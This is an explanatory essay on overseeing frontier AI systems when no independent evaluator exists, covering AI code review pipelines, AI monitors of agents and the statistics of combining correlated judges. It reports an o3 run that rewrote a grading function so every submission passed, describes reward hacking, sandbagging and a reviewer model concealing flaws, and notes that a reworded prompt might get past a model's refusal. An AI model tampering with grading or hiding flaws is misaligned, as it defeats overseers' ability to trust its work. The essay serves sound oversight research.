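# Overseeing an AI system when no equally capable independent evaluator exists

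## When only the system itself or its peers can judge its work

Overseeing an AI system means finding out what it has done, and whether it did it properly, in time to act on the answer. This requires a judge that can tell good output from bad, which could be a person, another model, or the same model in a second session. For most of the history of machine learning, people could be the judges because they could label a photograph or mark a translation better than the software could. Frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, can now sometimes write a code change or a research analysis that nobody available has both the skill and the time to check. The only possible judges are then the model itself, weaker models, and perhaps one or two rival models with similar designs. How far anyone can rely on their judgments, individually or together, is still an open question, though probability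 theory, studies of human experts and recent experiments on models are all relevant.

### What the judge is for

Developers need to judge a model's work at several stages, beginning with training. A model learns from a reward, which is a score that a judge gives its output, so a judge that gives high scores to the wrong things will train the model to produce them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) identifies the central difficulty as supplying accurate training supervision when a task is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. Later, someone must decide whether to use a particular output, such as a piece of code written for a product. Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, also need monitoring while they work. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute,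 lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring can detect. After an incident, someone has to work out from the logs what the agent did. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* groups this task with auditing before deployment and monitoring during use.

A bad judge does more damage at some of these points than at others. A wrong approval lets one faulty change through, but a systematic error in the training signal affects everything the model does afterwards, including any later judging of other models' work.

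### Why a capable outsider may be missing

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recounts two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The 2016 definition describes a shortage of time, which Bodkin and colleagues think will become a problem long before models produce work that experts can't understand.

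The figures for software support them so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that the number of changes landing per day in Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes the problem to relative speed. Review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but agents now write code far faster than anyone reads it.

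Bodkin and colleagues also measured how human review changed in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024 on changes with traceable AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. Some of the fall may be due to the volume of code, because the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much, and reviewers who wrote as many comments as before would still show a lower rate. Either way, each line gets less human attention. Open-source projects are an imperfect guide to what happens inside the large developers, but staff there describe something similar. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

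More reviewers would ease the shortage of time but would not help where the work lies outside their expertise. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a "dependency trap" in which people most want AI systems in areas where expert human judgment is unreliable or scarce, yet need human judgment to be confident that the systems are reliable there.

A rival company's model is the obvious choice of substitute evaluator, but it is less independent than it looks. The few frontier developers train on largely overlapping public text and use similar architectures and methods of learning from feedback, so their models could easily make the same mistakes.

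### A large code change

Suppose a frontier model has rewritten the part of a large program that handles logins and permissions. The change runs to forty thousand lines across several hundred files. It comes with a report that the tests pass, that a security review found nothing serious, and that the change is safe to release. An engineer must decide by evening whether to believe the report, but reading the change properly would take weeks.

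The report can be wrong because the model overlooked a flaw, put one there, or found one and left it out. A judge's good record of catching oversights does not show that it can also catch deliberate concealment.

The case is invented, but the Claude Code team at Anthropic, which makes a coding agent, faces a version of it every day. Claude writes about 90% of the product's own code. Wang describes what happens to a typical change. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote it. More agents then look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each suspected bug is real, and a separate security review follows. A classifier rates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, though some parts of the code always need a person's approval. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use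 the new version before the public does, and engineers can quickly undo a change that causes problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights from Wang's account that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind and that one change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

The results look good on the measures available. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to reverse fell by more than 40%. But engineers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault, and a subtle hole in a permissions system can go unnoticed for years. The figures in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* have the same gap. The AI reviewer found problems in 84% of changes of more than a thousand lines, 7.5 problems on average, and engineers marked fewer than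 1% of its findings as incorrect, which is a low rate of false alarms. The engineer with the forty thousand lines needs to know what share of real flaws the reviewer missed, and nobody can calculate that without knowing about flaws the reviewer did not find.

### The judges available

The easiest arrangement is for the model to judge its own work. In a fresh session, it is free of the earlier conversation's influence and will catch the kind of slips an author catches on a second reading. But it is still the same trained network, so whatever led it to overlook a flaw once may well do so again. It may also favour output that resembles its own.

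Alternatively, one comparable model from another developer does the judging. That means handing confidential code to a competitor, and the competitor's model may not cooperate. When Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested models as auditors of agent logs, two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task. (They suspect that a reworded prompt would have got round the refusal.)

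Weaker models can also do the judging, either one at a time or as a panel, which combines several judges' verdicts by a fixed rule such as a majority vote, with equal or unequal weights. Weaker models are cheap enough to read everything. Their developers have usually studied them for longer, and a model with modest abilities is less likely to carry off an elaborate deception. *Confirmation bias* describes a weaker "trusted" judge overseeing a powerful "untrusted" model as the common framing in research on scalable oversight. The drawback is the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the judged system is than its judge on some stated measure. A weaker judge will probably miss a flaw that only a very strong programmer would notice.

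In practice, developers mix these arrangements and rely on their own models. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), companies now oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, which they often build from their own unreleased models. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual division of labour, in which monitors read the transcripts and human reviewers examine what the monitors flag. Human reviewers therefore never see a failure that the monitor shares with the agent.

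### Three kinds of independence

A natural answer is to make the judge independent. Engineers who review safety-critical software have long asked for independence, and they found they had to specify what kind. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government guide for agencies that hire such reviewers, follows the engineering standard IEEE 1012 and requires managerial, technical and financial independence. NASA's software handbook gives nearly the same list. For AI judges, a slightly different division is more useful.

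Independence of organisation means the judge answers to a body other than the developer. Independence of interests means nobody who runs or pays for the judge gains from a particular verdict. Independence of errors means the judge's mistakes are not predictable from those of the system it judges. The term "independent judge", without qualification, will mean a judge with independence of errors.

Shared errors need separate treatment because a reviewer's overall catch rate may not show how well it catches the flaws the author missed. Suppose fifty of a thousand changes contain a serious flaw that the authoring model missed, and the reviewer catches 80% of serious flaws in general. If the reviewer's misses are independent of the author's, about ten of the fifty get through. If both models miss the same kinds of flaw, nearly all fifty may get through, and the reviewer can still score 80% on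 a general test because it does well on flaws the author would have caught anyway.

Organisational independence does not guarantee either of the other two kinds of independence. An outside auditor may depend on the developer's fees, or need the developer's goodwill to keep its access to models and data; Bodkin and colleagues count both as conflicts of interest. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a September 2026 open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, asks that organisations evaluating AI companies from the inside not be owned or governed by those companies, have no other significant business with them, and receive no payment that depends on the findings. These are sensible terms for organisation and interests, but an evaluator could meet all of them and still use the developer's own model to read the logs, as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier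 models, did when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

A competitor's model may make many of the same errors as the developer's model, even though the competitor is a separate organisation and might even profit from finding faults. Conversely, a developer can run a conventional analysis program that searches code for known dangerous patterns by fixed rules. The program's errors will look little like a language model's, but the developer owns it and is free to ignore what it finds.

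Among people, technical independence makes reviewers' errors largely independent of the builders' errors, because the reviewers did not build the system and bring their own training and habits. NASA reports that on major projects such as the Space Shuttle, issues came to light well into operations even though its best engineers were involved, and that new tools and new perspectives bring such issues out. A second copy of a model is technically independent in the literal sense that it took no part in writing the change, but it does not bring a new perspective in NASA's sense.

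### When checking is easier than producing

None of this matters much where checking is easy. A model may write a mathematical proof in the formal language of a proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic. Finding the proof can take abilities that no person has, but the checker's verdict does not depend on how clever or honest the author was. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that is usually a much shorter job.

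Code with tests comes close to this, provided that the tests cover all the required behaviour and the model cannot tamper with them. Hall and Thompson describe a run in which OpenAI's o3 model tampered with the grading. The model had to build a system to solve a programming contest problem. Its code shared a library with the grading program, and the model rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

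In security review, a verdict of "unsafe" is easier to check than a verdict of "safe". A reviewer that calls a change unsafe can supply an attack for anyone to run. It can't supply a comparable demonstration that a change is safe, because that would mean ruling out a practically endless number of possible attacks. Its failure to find an attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that it is good at finding attacks, and that ability is in doubt. Research judgments are even harder to check, because whether a result will hold up elsewhere, or whether a line of work deserves another year, may stay unsettled long after the decision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds the same divide in the evidence on training methods: scoring each step of a model's reasoning works well in mathematics, where a step can have a verifiable answer, but open-ended agent work often lacks anything to score against.

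Most real tasks contain both sorts of question. In the forty-thousand-line change, a machine can check whether the code compiles and the old tests still pass, but the engineer needs a judge to determine whether the new permission rules allow unauthorized access.

### Measuring a judge

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with ground truth, the correct verdicts established without relying on that judge. Each correct verdict recorded for an item is a label. MALT, the METR collection of logs that Hall and Thompson used, contains labels obtained in two ways. Human reviewers read records of agents at work and marked cases of reward hacking, which is cheating to score well on a task. For sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, researchers mostly created the cases themselves by instructing a model to sabotage its task and then cutting the instruction out of its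 recorded reasoning. The researchers know the correct labels for these cases because they staged them, but staged sabotage may not look much like spontaneous sabotage. Human reviewers' labels cover behaviour that arose without staging, but their accuracy depends on the reviewers' judgment.

A judge can also state how confident it is, and it is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated judge calls a hundred changes safe with 90% confidence in each, about ninety of them should be safe. A calibrated judge may still be weak, but its user can at least tell when to look for a second opinion. Developers can measure both accuracy and calibration by asking the judge questions with known answers, called calibration questions, before they rely on it where the answers are unknown. They can also use the results to decide how much weight to give each member of a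 panel.

Testing a reviewer on cases with known answers is informative only to the extent that those cases resemble the ones with unknown answers. They may not, because the cases with known answers tend to be the ones that are easy to check. For example, a reviewer that catches 95% of planted bugs may still miss many of the kinds of bug that people don't think to plant.

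## The mathematics of pooling judgments

When no single judge is good enough, the obvious remedy is to combine several judgments. These may come from one model answering the same question repeatedly (self-aggregation) or from a panel of different judges. Combining judgments removes some errors and leaves others unchanged, and probability theory gives a fairly precise account of which.

### Averaging one model's estimates

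The simplest case is a numerical estimate. Suppose a model estimates how many hours an engineer would need to review a code change properly, and the right answer is 40. Over many fresh sessions, its answers average 30 hours, with a standard deviation of 15. The bias is the 10-hour gap between the average answer and the right one. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 225.

Write the error of a single answer as b + e, where b is the bias and e is a random part that averages zero and has variance s². The average of n answers has an error of b plus the average of the n random parts. When we square this and take its expected value, the cross term vanishes, because the random parts average zero. If the answers are independent draws, the variance of their sum is ns², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². So

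expected squared error = b² + s²/n

One answer has an expected squared error of 100 + 225 = 325, which corresponds to a typical error of 18 hours. Averaging nine answers reduces the squared error to 125, or a typical error of about 11 hours, and averaging 225 answers reduces it to 101, or just over 10 hours. The typical error never falls below 10 hours, because averaging shrinks only the second term.

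Someone using such an average can see how much the answers scatter but not how biased they are. After 225 answers, the average is stable to within about an hour, which makes it look precise, but it is still off by 10 hours.

### Judges whose errors overlap

Different judges may have different biases, so a panel can cancel errors that repeated answers from one model never will. How much error the panel cancels depends on r, the correlation between the judges' errors. r is 0 if knowing one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together.

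Take n judges whose errors average zero over many questions, with the same variance s² and the same correlation r between every pair. The variance of the sum of their errors contains n terms of s², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

A panel of m fully independent judges would have variance s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

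m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r. With r = 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth just under 2.

| Error correlation | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived the result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Each judge's error can be split into a part that all the judges share, with variance rs², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − r)s². A ceiling exists because averaging shrinks the second part towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. On any one question, the shared part behaves like the bias of a single model.

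A less accurate judge can be a better addition to a panel than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing judges. Suppose the first judge has an error variance of 1. Adding an equally accurate judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the first judge's lowers the variance of the average only to 0.95. Adding a worse judge, with variance 1.5 but uncorrelated errors, lowers it to 0.625. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit Hogarth (1978) with the same insight, based on a formula they show to be essentially equivalent to Clemen and Winkler's. Diversity here means weakly correlated errors, as Douven (2026) specifies in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, and not just a wide spread of estimates, since two judges can give very different numbers and both be too low.

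The r in the formula has to be a correlation between errors. Studies of human experts often report the correlation between their opinions, which can be high simply because the experts are accurate. Suppose each expert's forecast correlates at 0.9 with the truth and the remaining variation is independent noise. Any two experts' forecasts will then correlate at 0.81, yet the correlation between their average forecast and the truth will approach 1 as more experts are added. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and higher ones in economic modelling and sports forecasting, and take them to suggest that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile, but correlations this high can also occur when adding experts improves the average.

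Researchers have begun to apply the formula to the errors of model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two votes, and *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6, although that panel still beat each of its members. These figures are approximate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula translates directly into the variance of raw errors only if the judges' error variances are equal, which for right-or-wrong verdicts means that the judges are equally accurate. If some judges are much better than others, equal weights are probably not the best choice anyway.

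### Majority votes

An overseer often needs a verdict, such as safe or unsafe, and the natural way to combine verdicts is a vote. The classic result on voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If the number of judges is odd, their errors are independent, and each is right with the same probability above one half, then the majority's probability of being right increases with the number of judges and approaches 1.

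If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. Those probabilities are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, which add up to 83.7%. With eleven such judges the majority is right 92.2% of the time, and with twenty-one it is right 97.4% of the time. By the same theorem, pooling lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. Five independent judges who are each right 30% of the time produce a correct majority only 16.3% of the time.

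Independence is the weak premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes it as a mistake to assume that judges who never communicate must err independently. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, they are likely to reach the same wrong verdict. For models, the shared causes of error would include overlapping training text and the prompt that every judge receives.

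Suppose that 20% of code changes come with misleading documentation. Each of the five judges is right 10% of the time on those changes and 85% of the time on the others, which is still 70% overall. Suppose also that the judges' errors are independent within each group of changes. The majority of five is then right 78.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% if their errors were fully independent. Adding more judges of this kind can never raise the panel's accuracy above 80%, because a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong on the changes with misleading documentation.

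Treating each situation separately rarely rescues Condorcet's conclusion, even though judges' errors could be independent within a situation. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in their encyclopedia entry that to make independence plausible, we have to specify the situation in detail, including whatever might mislead several judges at once. But the more detail we specify, the more likely it is that judges are usually wrong in some of the situations. Independence is therefore plausible only within narrow classes of cases, whereas competence is plausible on average over a broad class. They propose a theorem that requires only that judges tend towards competence. For example, situations in which a judge has a 70% chance of being right must be at least as common as those in which the chance is 30%. Larger majorities are still more accurate under this theorem, but their accuracy converges on the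 share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half of any neutral cases.

Other work allows for correlation directly. In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) reports that Ladha showed in 1992 that large majorities still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters is small enough. (Covariance is correlation before it is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.) Pivato's own generalisation requires the average covariance to become small as the group grows. A town might meet this condition if each resident is influenced by only a few neighbours. A panel of models with a constant correlation of 0.5 does not, because adding members does not bring the average covariance close to zero. Pivato also cites a result by Dietrich and List that fits such a panel better. If all voters rely on the same few sources, even a very large crowd is no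 more reliable than those sources. Kaniovski (2008) proved that enlarging a positively correlated jury can even make it less reliable, up to a certain size.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily buy and sell calls on large US stocks by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, without letting the models confer. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying more than 95% of the time. Their error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, practically no gain over a single model, whereas three independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. Stock picking is an extreme case, because models that nearly always recommend buying will be right and wrong together almost by definition. A panel of reviewers that nearly always approves would have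 the same problem.

Zhang also notes that accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine how often a majority of three is right. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time, with zero correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, but the same accuracies and correlations allow anything from 73% to 91%. At the top of that range, a judge errs either alone, and is outvoted, or together with both of the others. At the bottom, all three never err at once, but two of them err together 27% of the time, making the majority wrong. The effective number of judges is therefore only a rough guide to a vote, though it is a good guide to an average of estimates.

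### One model voting with itself

Self-consistency means sampling one model many times and taking the most common answer. This resembles a jury vote, but the samples share the weaknesses of the one network that produced them, even if they are independent in the sense that no session influences another.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 60% of the questions, each sample has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 40% it has a 30% chance. A single sample is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66% of the time. Taking a majority vote over several samples raises accuracy on the first group and lowers it on the second.

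| Samples | Right on the 60% | Right on the 40% | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 66.0% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 12.6% | 64.9% |
| 21 | almost 100% | 2.6% | 61.1% |
| very many | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

A vote moves the result on each question towards the answer the model already favours. With very many samples, the model correctly answers every question it was more likely to get right than wrong, and gets all the others wrong. Its accuracy becomes the share of questions in the first group, 60%. It loses the 12 percentage points that came from its 30% chance of answering the harder questions correctly.

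The majority vote makes the model's answers more consistent but lowers their accuracy by six points. Two single samples give the same answer to 72% of the questions, whereas two majority votes, each over very many samples, agree on practically all of them. Someone who measured only agreement would mistake this for a large improvement.

The small rise at three samples makes this harder to notice. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) completely classifies such curves for yes-or-no questions and shows that they can rise, fall, or change direction repeatedly. In one example, a model that is right 75% of the time on a single call improves until the fifth call, then declines towards 70%. Accuracy rises early because of questions the model is much more likely to get right than wrong, and falls later because of questions it is slightly more likely to get wrong, since a small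 lean takes many votes to show. Liu proves that without further assumptions, no fixed set of vote sizes is enough to determine where the curve will end, so a developer who sees improvement across one, three and five samples can't safely assume it will continue.

Much depends on the questions having only two answers. If a question has many possible answers and the wrong samples scatter among them, a correct answer with a 30% share may still be the most common, in which case voting will find it. Liu shows that when the correct answer has a share between one third and one half, the accuracy of a very large vote can be 0% or 100%, depending on whether the wrong votes concentrate on one alternative or split evenly between two. This scattering helps self-consistency on problems with a numerical answer, which have many possible wrong answers, but it can't help a judge that must choose between "safe"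 and "unsafe", because every wrong vote goes to the same answer.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) divides the variability of a model's right-or-wrong score into randomness within a question, which voting can remove, and differences between questions, which it cannot. This corresponds to the earlier split between variance and bias. For the model in the table, the total variance is 0.224, of which 0.138 lies within questions and 0.086 between them. The between-question share, 38.5%, is also the correlation between two samples' errors. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, unlimited samples from this model are therefore worth at most 2.6 independent judges. The actual vote nevertheless does worse than a single sample. For a fixed accuracy and correlation, the result of voting depends on how many questions the model gets right less than half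 the time, which the effective number of judges does not measure.

Experiments are needed to show whether real models resemble the one in the table. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small models, where voting lowered accuracy on most of 198 hard science problems even though average accuracy rose slightly.

### Whether a source can vouch for itself

The calculation used figures of 90% and 30%, which nobody can obtain without ground truth. A developer with no labels would know only how often the model agrees with itself. The next question is whether enough of the model's own answers could still establish that it is reliable.

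Philosophers have discussed a general form of this question, mostly about the senses. William Alston argued that we can't show a basic source of belief, such as perception or memory, to be reliable without at some point relying on that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* illustrates the difficulty with the simplest attempt, a track record. I collect a large sample of beliefs I formed by sight, work out what proportion were true, and conclude that my eyesight is reliable. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* sets the argument out in steps, and the problem is the second step, the premise that the sampled beliefs are true, because I know this only by having looked.

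Jonathan Vogel illustrated this fault with an example in 2000. Roxanne has never tested whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. Each day she reads it, believes the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and notes that the gauge was correct. After ten days she has a perfect record and concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. One persuasive diagnosis is that her procedure could not have counted against the gauge, since she would have recorded ten successes even if it were broken. Stewart Cohen described a related problem of "easy knowledge". If I may conclude that a table is red because it looks red, I may apparently go on to conclude that it is not a white table under red light, although I have done nothing to rule that out.

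If a developer has a model grade a hundred of its own verdicts, and the model grades each one by repeating the reasoning that produced it, the model is guaranteed to score 100 whether or not the verdicts are correct.

Alston thought that circular arguments could still justify their conclusions, a view with more serious drawbacks than he supposed, according to *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*. Internet Infidels recounts that he also gave some weight to what he called significant self-support, such as our success in using perception and reasoning to predict and control events. Neither point helps the overseer much. A circular argument that works only if the source is reliable can't help someone find out whether it is. Successful prediction is better evidence because it can fail, but checking a model this way means running the code or waiting for the result, and in the hard cases nobody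 can do either in time.

Unlike perception as a whole, a model can be checked by independent means on some questions. Where a proof checker or a set of labels exists, we can use it to test the model, just as Roxanne could use a dipstick to test her fuel gauge. Alston's circularity problem remains for the other questions, and a second model trained on much the same text may not solve it, because it may share the first model's faults.

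The best defense of self-checking is that a model, unlike Roxanne's procedure, can contradict itself. If two samples give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, we can tell that one of them is wrong without knowing the correct answer. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) defines self-consistency error as the probability that a fresh answer differs from the model's most probable answer. If the model gives the minority answer to a yes-or-no question 10% of the time, its error rate on that question is either 10% or 90%, so it is at least 10%. Averaged over many such questions, self-consistency error is therefore a lower bound on the true error rate. For the model in the table, self-consistency error is 18% and the true error rate of a single sample is 34%.

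Repeated sampling gives no useful bound on accuracy. An observer without labels would see that the answers split 90 to 10 on some questions and 70 to 30 on the rest, but not which side was right. Those splits are compatible with any single-sample accuracy from 18% to 82%, and with any majority-vote accuracy from 0 to 100%. More sampling would measure the splits more precisely but would not narrow these ranges.

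Inconsistency is still useful for deciding which questions to check. In the example, an engineer who checked every question with a 70 to 30 split would find all of the vote's mistakes. With labels for a sample of questions, a developer could learn that the model's answers at that split were usually wrong and reverse them. But the example makes this easy, because the model is inconsistent exactly where it is wrong. A model that has firmly learned something false will repeat it in ninety-nine sessions out of a hundred, and the question will look like one of the easiest in the set.

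## The mathematics of weighting judges

Equal voting gives a judge that is right 90% of the time the same weight as one that is right 60% of the time. When judges differ that much, unequal weights should do better, and if the judges are independent, the best weights can be calculated from their accuracies using probability theory. Finding out each judge's accuracy is harder.

### Weights from known accuracies

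Suppose several judges each vote "safe" or "unsafe" on a code change. Safe and unsafe changes are equally common, each judge has a known probability p of being right on either kind, and the judges' errors are independent. If the change is really safe, the probability of getting this particular set of votes is a product, with a factor of p for every judge that voted "safe" and 1 − p for every judge that voted "unsafe". If the change is really unsafe, the factors swap. Dividing one product by the other leaves p/(1 − p) for each "safe" vote and its inverse for each "unsafe" vote. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each judge has the weight

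w = ln(p/(1 − p))

A judge's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. It depends only on the judge's own accuracy, so it stays the same when other judges join or leave. A judge with 50% accuracy has zero weight, and a less accurate one has negative weight because its vote is evidence for the opposite verdict. The side with the greater total weight is more likely to be right, so choosing that side is right at least as often as any other rule. This result goes back to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) and Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

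| Accuracy | Weight | Unanimous 60% judges needed to outvote it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 6 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 12 |

Shapley and Grofman give the example of a panel with two judges who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. An equal vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the strong judges alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under it, the two strong judges decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

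Now suppose that the 90% judge is the system under review, voting on its own work, and that six independent weaker models at 60% also vote. They can overrule the system only if all six vote against it. When the system is wrong, this happens 0.6⁶ = 4.7% of the time, so more than 95% of its errors stand. Adding the six judges raises the accuracy of the final verdict from 90.0% to 90.1%. With only five weaker judges, the weighted vote would always match the system's own verdict.

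The weights here produce the most accurate verdict, but an overseer often wants to find the cases in which the system is wrong. For that, it makes sense to leave out the system's vote. A majority of seven independent 60% judges is right 71% of the time. If the system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 changes, the majority will disagree with it on about 71 of those, but also on about 261 of the 900 it got right. These disagreements are useful if somebody can examine all 332 changes closely.

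The formula also assumes that a judge is equally reliable in both directions, which is doubtful for a system reviewing itself. Suppose 95% of its changes are safe, and it passes 98% of the safe ones and 90% of the flawed ones. It is right 93.6% of the time, which would earn it a weight of 2.68. But a "safe" verdict is only 1.09 times as likely for a safe change as for a flawed one, and the logarithm of 1.09 is 0.09. An "unsafe" verdict is five times as likely for a flawed change, which makes it worth 1.61. The system's admission of a flaw should therefore count for a lot, and its approval for almost nothing. (Unequal numbers of safe and flawed changes matter less. They add a constant to one side of the sum, and the judges' weights stay as they were.)

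Independence matters more, because six weaker models that always make the same mistakes count as one judge with a weight of 0.41 and should never outvote the strong one. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting correlated voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and weighting each bloc as a single voter according to its accuracy. Models from one developer might form a bloc. The method works well only if the correlation between blocs is small, which is uncertain for models from different developers.

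In practice, someone has to measure each p with calibration questions, as Cooke's method does for human experts. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, studied weights based on such measurements. When the accuracies are uncertain, no single rule is best for all the values they might have. Inserting the measured accuracy into the formula can also give very poor results after a short test, because a judge that answers ten questions out of ten gets an infinite weight and alone determines the panel's decision. One remedy is to add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the judge's record, which makes the accuracy 11/12 and the weight 2.40. For very short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the measured accuracy minus one half, but a panel using it can't take full advantage of one outstanding judge.

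Even a moderately long test gives only a rough estimate of a judge's weight. If a judge is right 90% of the time and the test has 50 questions, the 95% confidence interval for its weight runs from about 1.3 to 3.1. Across that range, the number of judges needed to outvote it goes from four to eight, assuming each is right 60% of the time and they all agree.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

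Calibration questions require labels, which an overseer lacks. Statisticians have known for decades, however, that a judge's pattern of agreement with other judges can reveal its accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied this idea to patient records, where several observers may record an answer and nobody knows the true one. Their procedure estimates the probable true answers from the observers' records and current error rates, re-estimates each observer's error rates as if those answers were correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

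Machine-learning researchers use the same idea in weak supervision, a way of labelling training data by combining many unreliable sources. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs only three judges at a time and no repeated steps. Each vote is +1 for "safe" or −1 for "unsafe", and the unknown truth is coded the same way. A vote multiplied by the truth is +1 if the judge is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the judge is right with probability p, the average of this product is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This average is the judge's advantage, a, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect judge.

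Nobody can observe a directly, but anyone can multiply two judges' votes together and average the result over many changes. Call this average M₁₂ for judges 1 and 2. It equals the share of changes on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Because the truth multiplied by itself is always 1, multiplying both votes by the truth leaves their product unchanged. If the classes are balanced, each judge is equally accurate on both, and errors are independent given the truth, then M₁₂ = a₁a₂. The same holds for the other pairs, which gives three equations for three unknowns, and

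a₁ = √(M₁₂ × M₁₃ / M₂₃)

If three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, their advantages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of changes, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%, so the averages are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Without using any labels, the formula gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 90%.

Flawed changes are usually a minority, and a judge may be better at recognising safe changes than flawed ones. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) extends the method to such cases, provided that the user knows how common each class is. But an overseer uses the judges largely to find out how common flawed changes are. The error bound in these cases also shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving it takes sixteen times as many items.

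This method also assumes independent errors, and it overestimates the judges' accuracy when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 68% of changes and M is 0.36, which gives the correct estimate of 80%. If they share enough errors to agree on 82% of changes, M is 0.64 for every pair, the estimated advantage is √0.64 = 0.8, and the method rates all three judges at 90%. An error correlation of 0.44 is enough to produce this overestimate. At that correlation, any two judges are both wrong on 11% of changes, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

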